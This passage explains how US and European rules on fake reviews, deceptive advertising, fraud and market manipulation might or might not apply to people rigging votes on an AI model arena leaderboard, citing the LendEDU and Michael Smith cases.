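In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation.

It is unclear whether the rule covers arena votes. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation of a product that a consumer submits and that appears on a site for displaying such evaluations. A rating counts even without text, so a vote might too. However, an arena voter compares answers from two unnamed models, and Arena publishes a score calculated from all the votes instead of displaying each one. The rule also prohibits trade in fake followers, views and similar signs of influence on social media, but a model's score is probably not one of these.

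A broader U.S. law against deceptive business practices could apply if a developer rigged its rank and then advertised it. But the Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a developer for a first violation of that law, so the threat is weaker than under the rule on reviews. Competitors might also sue for false advertising.

The same law can apply to the operator of a ranking. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, had sold higher positions in rankings it called objective. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. An arena that secretly sold positions would risk similar action, but selling evaluations to the companies it ranks is not the same offence.

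Fraud laws are easiest to apply when fake activity produces a payment. In 2024, U.S. prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to stream his songs billions of times and collect more than $10 million in royalties. A fake arena vote doesn't earn a developer royalties, so a prosecutor would have to connect it to a sale or an investment.

The connection is much clearer when someone rigs a leaderboard to win money in a prediction market, because the payout depends directly on the false votes. U.S. law prohibits manipulation in the markets that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, which include some prediction markets. Whether the prohibition covers a particular bet depends on where and how the bettor placed it.

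European consumer law also bans fake reviews that promote products, but here too an arena vote may not count as a review. No regulator appears to have brought a case over votes on an AI leaderboard. A regulator would first need to find out who cast the votes, and most of the evidence would be in the arena's own records.
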